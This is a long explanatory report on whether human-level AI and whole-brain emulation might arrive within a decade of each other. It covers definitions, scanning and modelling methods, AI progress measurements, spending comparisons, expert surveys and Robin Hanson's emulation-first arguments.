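# Could Human-Level AI and Whole-Brain Emulation Arrive Together?

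## The two technologies and what arriving together would mean

Human-level artificial intelligence and whole-brain emulation are two proposed ways to give a machine a person's mental abilities. To achieve the first, engineers design and train software to do what people can do, by whatever internal means work. Researchers pursuing the second want to copy a brain by mapping its cells and their connections, learning how those parts behave, and running the result as a program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the two as separate routes in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, describes one as developing intelligent algorithms by hand and the other as replicating a human brain in great detail. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a fly's whole brain. Whether anybody has built human-level AI depends on how the term is defined.

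### Human-level AI

In this report, human-level AI means AI that is not copied from a brain and does nearly all cognitive work as well as a person. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence. "Nearly all" and "as well as a person" are vague, and forecasters define them differently, which greatly affects the dates they give.

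The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about two thresholds. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the December 2024 round, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the first threshold by 2042 and the second only by 2098, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). One would expect the second to come no later than the first, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers are 56 years apart, though the different definitions and phrasing may explain some of the gap.

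Other definitions are less demanding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes one that requires AI to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The review attributes this wording to the AI Impacts surveys, which asked about every task, so even specialists confuse the thresholds. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work but sets a high standard for the rest. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

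Some forecasters define human-level AI by a test instead of by the jobs it can do. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, chose an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. A test gives a clear date, but AI may pass it before or after reaching human level. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raises this problem with the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus. The definition includes a robotics requirement, which AI might not meet until well after it can do remote work. Yet a system could also meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require it to carry through long projects.

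Under a loose definition, human-level AI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported a small online poll in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, exists now.

All these dates concern ability rather than use. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He uses "diffusion gap" for the years between that point and when AI actually does even half of such work.

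### Emulation and simulation

Whole-brain emulation is easier to define than human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that set the field's vocabulary, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves essentially as the original does. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing that machine's low-level workings, whereas a simulation only has to get the outward results right.

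They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a brain have a state x that changes with its inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny initial errors would grow until the model diverged from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the original might have taken.

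*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a diary. A language model trained on a person's entire diary would learn the statistical patterns of the text and could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory from its trace in the copied brain, or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than one would need to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

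According to Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment to emulate a brain. They do not need to know why a piece of cortex has the layout it has, or how intelligence arises from the whole. This gave emulation a clear target in 2008, while AI, in their view, had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

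The plan assumes scale separation, which means that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level of detail below which nothing further needs copying. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce a chip's logic without modelling its electric currents. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants placed the brain's level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in parts of each cell. According to the roadmap, whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as an open question. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

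### Recording, mapping and modelling

Work on emulation has three parts. Researchers begin by recording which neurons fire in a living brain, how fast, and in response to what. They use implanted electrodes, which pick up electrical signals, or microscopes aimed at neurons that glow when active. In some experiments they also switch chosen neurons on or off to learn what causes what. They use the recordings first to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions.

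The next step is to map the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, remove it, and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Electron microscopes photograph each section, software traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct the software's errors (proofreading). This produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections. Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry, so the map omits much of what determines a synapse's strength. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue enough for ordinary light microscopes to resolve the synapses, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins.

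The last part is the model. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that each digital neuron is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing. Even a simple neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and a detailed one can have millions. Modellers adjust them until the digital neurons fire as the recorded ones did. They then test the model on recordings they held back, and connect it to a virtual or robotic body to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

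*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo written with extensive help from the AI model Claude, divides the work of emulating a brain into two parts. Scanning maps the wiring of one brain. Functionalisation finds the rules by which the mapped neurons and synapses compute and change. An emulation needs both, because even a perfect scan can't run without the rules, and the rules alone don't describe any particular brain.

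Mapping destroys the brain because no instrument can image synapses deep inside a living one. The memo puts the necessary resolution at about 15 nanometres. Functional MRI brain scans resolve about 100 micrometres, more than 6,000 times too coarse. The best optical method for living tissue reaches about one micrometre, but only to a depth of a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. X-ray techniques may one day remove the need for slicing, but they also require chemically fixed tissue, so they would not work on a living brain. The memo's author doubts that even a far more intelligent AI could find a way round these limits, but admits to not having searched hard for one.

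A human emulation therefore requires the brain of someone who has died or is willing to die. Nobody can record every neuron in a large living brain, so the rules for simulating the mapped brain will have to come mostly from animals, cells in a dish, or molecular data.

### Four achievements under one name

A forecast of "human brain emulation" may refer to quite different machines. They can differ in whether the model can learn and, independently, in whether it reproduces a particular person.

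A model that cannot learn computes how neurons respond to their inputs but holds every long-term connection fixed. The memo calls this the frozen-weights approximation and predicts that it would produce plausible behaviour for seconds or minutes at most. Such a model might answer a question but would not remember the conversation an hour later.

To build a model that learns, researchers must add plasticity, the changes in synapses through which a brain learns and remembers. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and they form and vanish over days and weeks. These changes are hard to study because the methods that resolve individual synapses destroy the tissue, so each synapse can be imaged only once. Small errors in the model's plasticity rules could matter a good deal. Common drugs and lost sleep alter memory and mood in living people, and the memo's author expects such errors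 to shift an emulation's personality in a similar way.

A generic emulation draws on data from many brains and reproduces no particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's version shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can. It is less clear what it would know at first, since languages and trades are presumably stored in the wiring of the individuals who learned them. A personal emulation keeps the memories and character of one individual, and Sandberg and Bostrom ask that it retain most of that person's memories and skills. It requires a complete scan of that person's brain. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many organisms to get enough.

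For most paid work, an emulation's ability to learn matters more than whether it reproduces a particular person, so a generic emulation that learns might be enough. Someone who hopes to outlive their body, or who wants copies of one trusted colleague, needs a personal emulation that learns, which is the hardest combination to achieve.

Forecasts easily blur these distinctions. Schons estimates that a human brain could be emulated by the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, and the memo treats this as the date for a generic model with frozen weights. Schons does describe the model as generic, but he also says any viable emulation must have wiring that changes with activity, so the memo applies his date to a different kind of emulation.

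### The gap, and three senses of "together"

The gap is the year of the first human emulation minus the year of human-level AI, so it is positive if AI comes first and negative if emulation does. Calculating it requires a definition of both milestones. Changing only the definition of human-level AI can reverse the order. If the first human emulation ran in 2060, the gap would be plus 18 years using the AI Impacts date for AI that can do every task, but minus 38 years using the date for AI that can do every occupation.

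In the simplest sense, the two technologies arrive together if one follows the other within ten years. The ten-year cutoff is a convention, but a reasonable one, because it is short enough that the same workers and governments would face both at once.

People also say that two technologies may arrive together when the ranges of plausible dates overlap. This is a weaker claim, and it mostly reflects uncertainty about the dates. If each technology were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2070, independently of the other, the ranges would be identical, but the chance of both arriving within ten years of each other would be only about 44%.

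One technology may also lead to the other. AI that can do scientific work could finish an emulation much sooner than human researchers would, which the memo estimates would take a year or more after human-level AI. The gap could therefore be small, even though the same memo finds essentially no overlap between forecasts for AI and forecasts for emulation that assume AI does not arrive. The link can also run the other way, if partial knowledge of the brain goes into brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles or partial designs without copying a whole brain. In either case, subtracting one independent forecast from the other will give the wrong gap.

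The main views differ over which technology will arrive first and whether anyone should try to change the order. The memo's view is that human-level AI will come first, and that emulations will then arrive too late and cost too much to matter during the transition to more powerful systems. The economist Robin Hanson has argued the opposite. A sceptical reader on his blog, Overcoming Bias, summarised his thesis as saying that detailed emulations of adult brains, rather than ordinary software, would displace people from the economy. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on a proposal by the researcher known as davidad, explores speeding up emulation so that AI safety researchers could run as software, at higher speed. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that an emulation project, if it made much progress at all, would most likely solve only part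 of the problem, and that a partial solution would mainly speed up AI.

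## The view that AI comes first and emulation arrives too late to matter

Most people who have compared the two technologies expect human-level AI to come first, and many expect emulation to arrive too late to affect how the world adapts to AI. By then, they argue, companies will have AI that does the same work as emulations for less money, and governments will already have made the important decisions about AI.

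Emulation could still matter even if AI comes first. Evidence about pace, resources and past projects mainly helps predict which will arrive first. Whether a late emulation would matter depends on how quickly advanced AI could finish one, what it would cost to run, and what people want it for. Someone who wants to outlive their body, for example, has little reason to care which technology came first.

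### The pace of AI progress

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff give models a large set of tasks that people have also done and rate each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace that person for an hour of ordinary work.

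*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to METR's earlier estimate of four months. Doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about tenfold a year and go from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

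The models did much worse at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. As Newsroom America explained, developers have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This works well when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. Human-level AI would have to do this work too, so nobody can use a trend in checkable tasks to predict when it will arrive.

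The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the trend misleads even about computer science. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that test designers favour tasks they can grade mechanically, which are tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable detail.

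For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing some of Anthropic's internal records and interviewing the company's staff. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought the true speed-up in well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it called that share very uncertain.

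Researchers at Anthropic mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as each person in it.

METR gave reasons why the 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The figure could also be too low as a guide to the future if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't settle whether the figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make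 METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

The case for AI coming first can hold even if these numbers are well off. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI is 10 years away at the present rate of progress and human emulation is 30 years away. AI progress would have to slow to a third of its present rate, and stay there, for emulation to catch up. If METR has overestimated the pace by a factor of two, AI would be delayed but would still arrive before emulation.

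### Money and people

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallied their October guidance. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of this went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cited the *Financial Times*. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, so the total overstates spending on AI.

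The emulation field is tiny by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. Including everyone in the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software probably brings the number to no more than 5,000.

Spending on emulation is hard to separate from other neuroscience spending. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, excluding medical research on the brain, and emulation receives only part of that money. At their 2026 rate, the four technology companies spend $8 billion in four days.

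The comparison is rough because capital spending buys buildings and machines, many of which serve customers, while the neuroscience figure covers research and depends heavily on what counts as basic. Even if Schons's figure were five times too low, the four companies would still outspend the whole field by about 180 to 1 each year.

This imbalance will probably last, because a company can sell each new AI model and put the revenue towards the next, while an incomplete emulation has no such market. Schons accepts that researchers must offer funders something beyond basic science. He suggests that they might find energy-efficient algorithms in insect brains, or use digital brains to choose which neurons or brain areas a psychiatric treatment should target. If either idea proved commercially useful, emulation could begin to attract private money well before anyone emulated a person.

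Even with the money, emulation researchers could not spend it as quickly as AI companies do. Developers of language models started with text that was already on the internet, whereas emulation needs data that, by Schons's count, only a few thousand laboratories produce. The data-centre boom helps a little, because an emulation could run on chips bought for AI, but it does not supply the missing measurements.

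### The record of the large brain projects

The best-known attempt to build a digital brain, the Blue Brain Project, began in 2005 with the goal of simulating a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data, but says that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. An expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) was blunter, naming a branch of the Human Brain Project among many that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals".

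Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, one with 4.2 million neurons, or about 2% of the whole brain's total based on Schons's neuron counts for mice and rats. The modellers also had to assume much of the wiring, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is only about a cubic millimetre. A billion euros did not end the shortage of data, which seems to have held these projects back at least as much as a shortage of computing power.

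Critics of emulation point out that biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Schons replies that the field has changed. When Blue Brain started, nobody had built a computational model even of the worm, but researchers have now mapped complete fly brains and built several prototype models.

AI also had a poor record for decades. Its founders soon promised human-level machines within a few decades, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The paper also includes some answers from a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 respondents, 81% thought that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Few of them can have expected the systems of 2026. The failures of Blue Brain and the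 Human Brain Project are good evidence that emulation was not close in 2013, but weaker evidence about the 2040s.

### What experts have said

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a poll in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. (A later review credited this definition to the AI Impacts surveys, but it comes from this poll.) Respondents could choose any number of 17 options, and 29% chose whole-brain emulation.

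The groups behind that average differed sharply. Among people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, 46% chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI authors did. Judging by the group sizes, the conference-goers cast about two-thirds of all the votes for emulation. They were also the most likely to have encountered the idea, since Müller and Bostrom had hosted both conferences and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so the survey could easily have missed a view held by one in twenty of them.

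The poll did not ask which technology would arrive first. Someone could select emulation because brain research might inspire better AI, without expecting a working emulation soon. The respondents were also not especially good at predicting which method would succeed. Cognitive science was the most popular choice at 48%, and only 40% chose artificial neural networks, which developers have since used to build the leading systems.

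Caviola and Saad addressed the question more directly in February and March 2025, when they surveyed 67 experts on "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to count only systems that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. They asked which kinds of system could be conscious in principle, and then which kind would be the first digital mind.

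| Type of system | Chance it could be conscious in principle (median) | Chance it will be the first digital mind (median) | Chance it will be the first digital mind (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% | 47% |
| Brain simulation, including emulation | 88% | 15% | 18% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% | 12% |
| No digital mind, ever | – | 20% | 25% |

Respondents thought a brain simulation was the most likely of the three to be capable of consciousness, but gave it a much lower chance than machine learning of arriving first. In their written comments, they attributed this to the money going into machine learning, the record of the Human Brain Project, and the state of brain scanning. Because the experts had already largely accepted the arguments about money and track record, the survey does not independently confirm them.

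The 15% probably overstates the chance that emulation will arrive before human-level AI, because it concerns the first digital mind, which must be conscious. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2032 but believes it will feel nothing could still expect an emulation in 2070 to be the first digital mind. Their answer would raise the figure for brain simulation even though they expect AI to arrive 38 years earlier. The figure could instead understate the chance, since an emulation without consciousness would not count, but most respondents thought that emulations could be conscious.

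Caviola and Saad also asked directly about AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Respondents gave a median 27.5% chance that any digital mind would come before AGI. That figure includes conscious machine-learning systems, so the chance for emulation alone must be smaller, unless respondents counted an emulation as AGI.

Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously. The researchers warn that the forecasts could therefore overstate the chance that digital minds will arrive, or arrive soon. It is less clear whether this recruitment would bias the forecasts towards machine learning or brain simulation.

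### If AI stalls or people slow it down

If AI progress stalled for long enough, emulation could arrive first. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns mainly from text does not learn how the physical world behaves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training examples, and that engineers should combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning.

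The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks give the sceptics some support. But LeCun and Marcus both want engineers to build AI differently, and neither proposes to copy a brain. If they are right, AI companies will need a new method, and they have the money to search for one. The search could delay human-level AI by years. Emulation would clearly benefit only if every engineered approach failed for decades, which is a much stronger claim than either man makes.

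AI developers could run out of money before they run out of ideas, and a crash in AI investment seems quite possible. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reported that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026. According to Finance.ua, the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell to -$45.2 billion in the third quarter, from $36.4 billion a year before. Yet if the four companies cut their capital spending by 90%, they would still spend about 90 times as much each year as Schons's figure for basic neuroscience.

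METR looked for technical obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Infobae noted that METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and was not confident in the conclusion. Even if METR is right, the absence of a major obstacle for one year is weak evidence about whether AI progress will stall in the 2030s.

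People could also slow AI on purpose. Some AI companies paused training in 2026 after safety incidents. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was partway through its review at the time and later concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

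Pausing AI for weeks or months would hardly affect a race that may last decades. For emulation to come first, rival companies and governments would have to hold AI back for many years while letting brain research continue. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents also said that emulation before AGI would require a coordinated moratorium on AI.

The ban's effect on emulation would depend on what it covered. Caviola and Saad asked experts about a moratorium on creating any digital minds until 2040, and their opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. That moratorium would stop conscious emulations as well as conscious AI. A ban on advanced AI alone would still allow emulation, but it could slow the work by limiting researchers to the neuron-tracing software they already had.

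## The view that brain emulation could come first

Some people think emulation could come first because researchers would have a working brain to copy and to check the copy against. When this argument took shape, nobody had built human-level AI or could say what it would require.

The best-known versions of this view come from a small group. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the task of emulating a brain in their 2008 roadmap. Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Randal Koene both took part in the workshop that led to it and later made their own cases for emulation.

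### A known task

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers can measure their progress towards emulation. If engineers know what resolution a scan needs and how fast microscopes and computers are improving, they can estimate the earliest year in which an emulation would be affordable. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation might require only extrapolations of 2008 technology, and they knew of no comparable way to measure how far away AI was. They did not predict that emulation would come first, and mentioned that AI might overtake it.

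In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of the same name, Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer could study the software and write a new version, or write an emulator and run the old software without understanding it. In this comparison, AI developers are rewriting the mind from scratch, while emulation researchers only have to build the emulator.

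Hanson's argument for copying the human mind is economic. People modify old cities, languages and legal codes instead of designing replacements because the old ones contain so much detail adapted to so much else. He thinks the same holds for the human mind, and that the world economy has adapted to human minds, so whoever can copy all that detail should beat whoever has to reinvent it. Hanson made an even-odds bet on this with Joshua Fox, for the value of $3,000 invested in stock-market funds. They will settle it when non-biological minds first control more computing power than humans do. Hanson wins if emulations then control more of that power than other AI does.

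Language models weaken this argument. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models pick up a good deal of human knowledge and habit without anyone copying a brain. Writing leaves out much of what a brain contains, but training on it now gives developers an option besides copying the mind or reinventing it.

Emulation might also catch up suddenly. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to stealing a technology that somebody else keeps locked away. Better lock-picking tools yield nothing until the lock opens, when the whole technology becomes available at once. If that is right, the limited abilities of today's brain models are weaker evidence that emulation is far off than they would be for an ordinary technology.

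The weak point in the software comparison is that a programmer writing an emulator usually has the old machine's manual, whereas nobody has a manual for the brain. Hanson allows for this by saying that emulation needs good models of each kind of brain cell, as well as cheap parallel computers and detailed scans. Producing those models is functionalisation, which requires a great deal of understanding of cells, though not of thought.

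Sandberg and Bostrom titled one part of the roadmap "Little need for whole-system understanding", but they also wrote that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and some knowledge of higher-level brain activity to judge whether a model behaves properly.

How much researchers need to understand about the brain to emulate it depends on the model's level of detail. A model built from large modules would need little computing power, but researchers would have to know what each module computes. A model built from molecules would rely on well-understood physics but might need more computing power than anyone could supply. Most workshop participants favoured levels in between, which require substantial computing power and a substantial understanding of the brain.

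Poor understanding also makes mistakes hard to find. In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson doubts that access to emulations would help AI researchers much, because it is very hard to learn programming by inspecting other people's tangled code. An emulation team that didn't know how the brain's circuits work would have a similar problem. If its first model became inactive or had seizures, the team would struggle to tell whether the cause was the scan, the cell models or some missing chemistry.

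According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones goes further and argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate the brain's molecules. If he is right, being a well-defined task does not make emulation achievable.

A feasible, well-defined task can still take longer than a poorly understood one. Suppose emulation is certain to arrive in 2080, while human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2130. Emulation then has an even chance of coming first. If people learn enough about AI to narrow its range to 2030–2090, that chance drops to one in six. Ignorance about AI was a good reason to take emulation seriously in 2008. That reason is much weaker now that AI researchers have many, though flawed, measures of progress.

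### Hanson's timing argument

Hanson went beyond the roadmap by comparing dates. Over several years he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human ability. He did not ask when human-level AI would arrive, because he distrusts such answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the dates change with the wording of the question and that people are overconfident about abstract, distant things. The 56-year difference between the AI Impacts dates for tasks and for occupations supports his first point.

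Researchers typically told Hanson that their subfields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. Assuming a constant pace, he estimated that a typical subfield would need 200 to 400 years to cover the whole distance. He expected AI to take even longer to reach human level in most subfields, and he thought that slower improvement in computer hardware would delay it further.

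His estimate for emulation is looser. He thinks that computers, scanning and cell models could all be good enough within roughly a century, even if researchers have to model the brain in great detail. Emulation could take several centuries and still arrive first if ordinary AI took longer, so his argument does not depend on that date. In the talk he calls emulation plausible enough to be worth considering, a more modest claim than readers might expect from his bets.

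Ordinary AI would follow soon afterwards in calendar time. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI progress at today's pace correspond to 20 doublings. If emulations appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain. Hanson expects an economy run by emulations to double about once a month, so these would take ten months. If half of the growth came from making more emulations and half from innovation, AI would need 20 more doublings, which would take 20 months.

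Hanson emphasises that fast-running emulations would experience this gap as many centuries, though it would last less than two years for everyone else. So under the ten-year convention, even Hanson, the best-known advocate of the emulation-first view, expects the two technologies to arrive together. His critics think AI might follow even sooner. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about his book, argues that emulations of unusually intelligent people could more than double the speed of AI research.

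### What has happened to the extrapolation

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists only about 15 answers, which Hanson collected in various social settings from 2012 to 2017. The median answer is 5%, but the answers vary widely. Thore Husfeldt said that AI had come less than 0.5% of the way to human level at giving explanations people can understand, while two researchers said that it had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that fits a set of rules).

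AI Impacts wrote that only one respondent had seen progress speed up, but its table lists nine answers about acceleration: four speed-ups, three with no change and two slowdowns. Whether progress accelerates greatly affects the time remaining. A subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the past 20 years would need another 380 years at a constant pace, but about 48 if its pace doubled every ten years.

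*AGI Timelines* raised another problem with the method. Using the median subfield makes sense if AI needs progress in all of them, but less sense if success in one can make others obsolete. The post predicted that a small number of good approaches would do this, and gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of ordinary AI, granting his assumptions about emulations. Later progress supports the objection. Translation, question answering and programming used to be largely separate research areas, and developers now handle all of them with large neural networks trained on text.

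Hanson's figures for language have been especially poor predictors of later progress. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, and in 2016 Henry Kautz said 10%. At those rates, the field would have covered about another 13% by 2026 by Cardie's estimate, or 5% by Kautz's. Models now take instructions in ordinary English and finish some software tasks that would take a person a week. "Distance to human ability" is a vague measure, but these advances are hard to describe as a few per cent of progress.

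Hanson could reply that AI will reach human level only when it acquires the last skill it needs. The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks give this reply some support, but they do not show that the remaining skills will take centuries.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also had to revise their dates recently, but to earlier ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reviewed forecasts made in January of what AI would do in software engineering during 2026. With about ten months of the year left, the forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

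In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means an AI so good that its developer would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using it for software engineering. These forecasts cover software, not all human abilities, but assuming slow, constant progress looks wrong for the field where AI has the most practice.

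Some people who expect slower progress also reject Hanson's methods. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu say that Hanson likes to extrapolate from the small fraction of the economy that AI has automated. This gives a timeline of centuries, which they disagree with. They prefer to ask how many of the necessary capabilities AI has gained over the past 10 or 15 years, and how much computing power that took.

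In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 was making news, Hanson guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" to reach human level first than AI based on language models. Other kinds of AI could also get there first, so he may have given emulation less than a 50% chance. His median date for human-level AI of any kind was 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it would not come within 30 years. Hanson has a personal reason to distrust impressive demonstrations. In 1983 a few of them persuaded him to leave graduate school in physics for AI research, and he spent nine years in the field before deciding that he had been quite wrong.

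Robin Hanson has a bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether emulations will come before AI built from scratch. Barnett put the question to Metaculus users in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and around September 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. Metaculus users also gave him a 1% chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Losing that bet wouldn't refute a forecast for 2150, but it is relevant because Hanson uses AI's share of income to judge how close it is to replacing people.

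He also has an argument that depends less on emulation coming first. In *Why age of em will happen*, he reasons that software competes with human minds partly because its hardware keeps improving, while brains stay the same. Emulations would run on the same hardware as AI, so they could win back some jobs even after AI had taken most of them. In his book he had given at least a 5% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future, and in this post he raised it to 80%. The higher figure is about whether emulations will find plenty of paid work once they exist, not whether they will arrive before AI.

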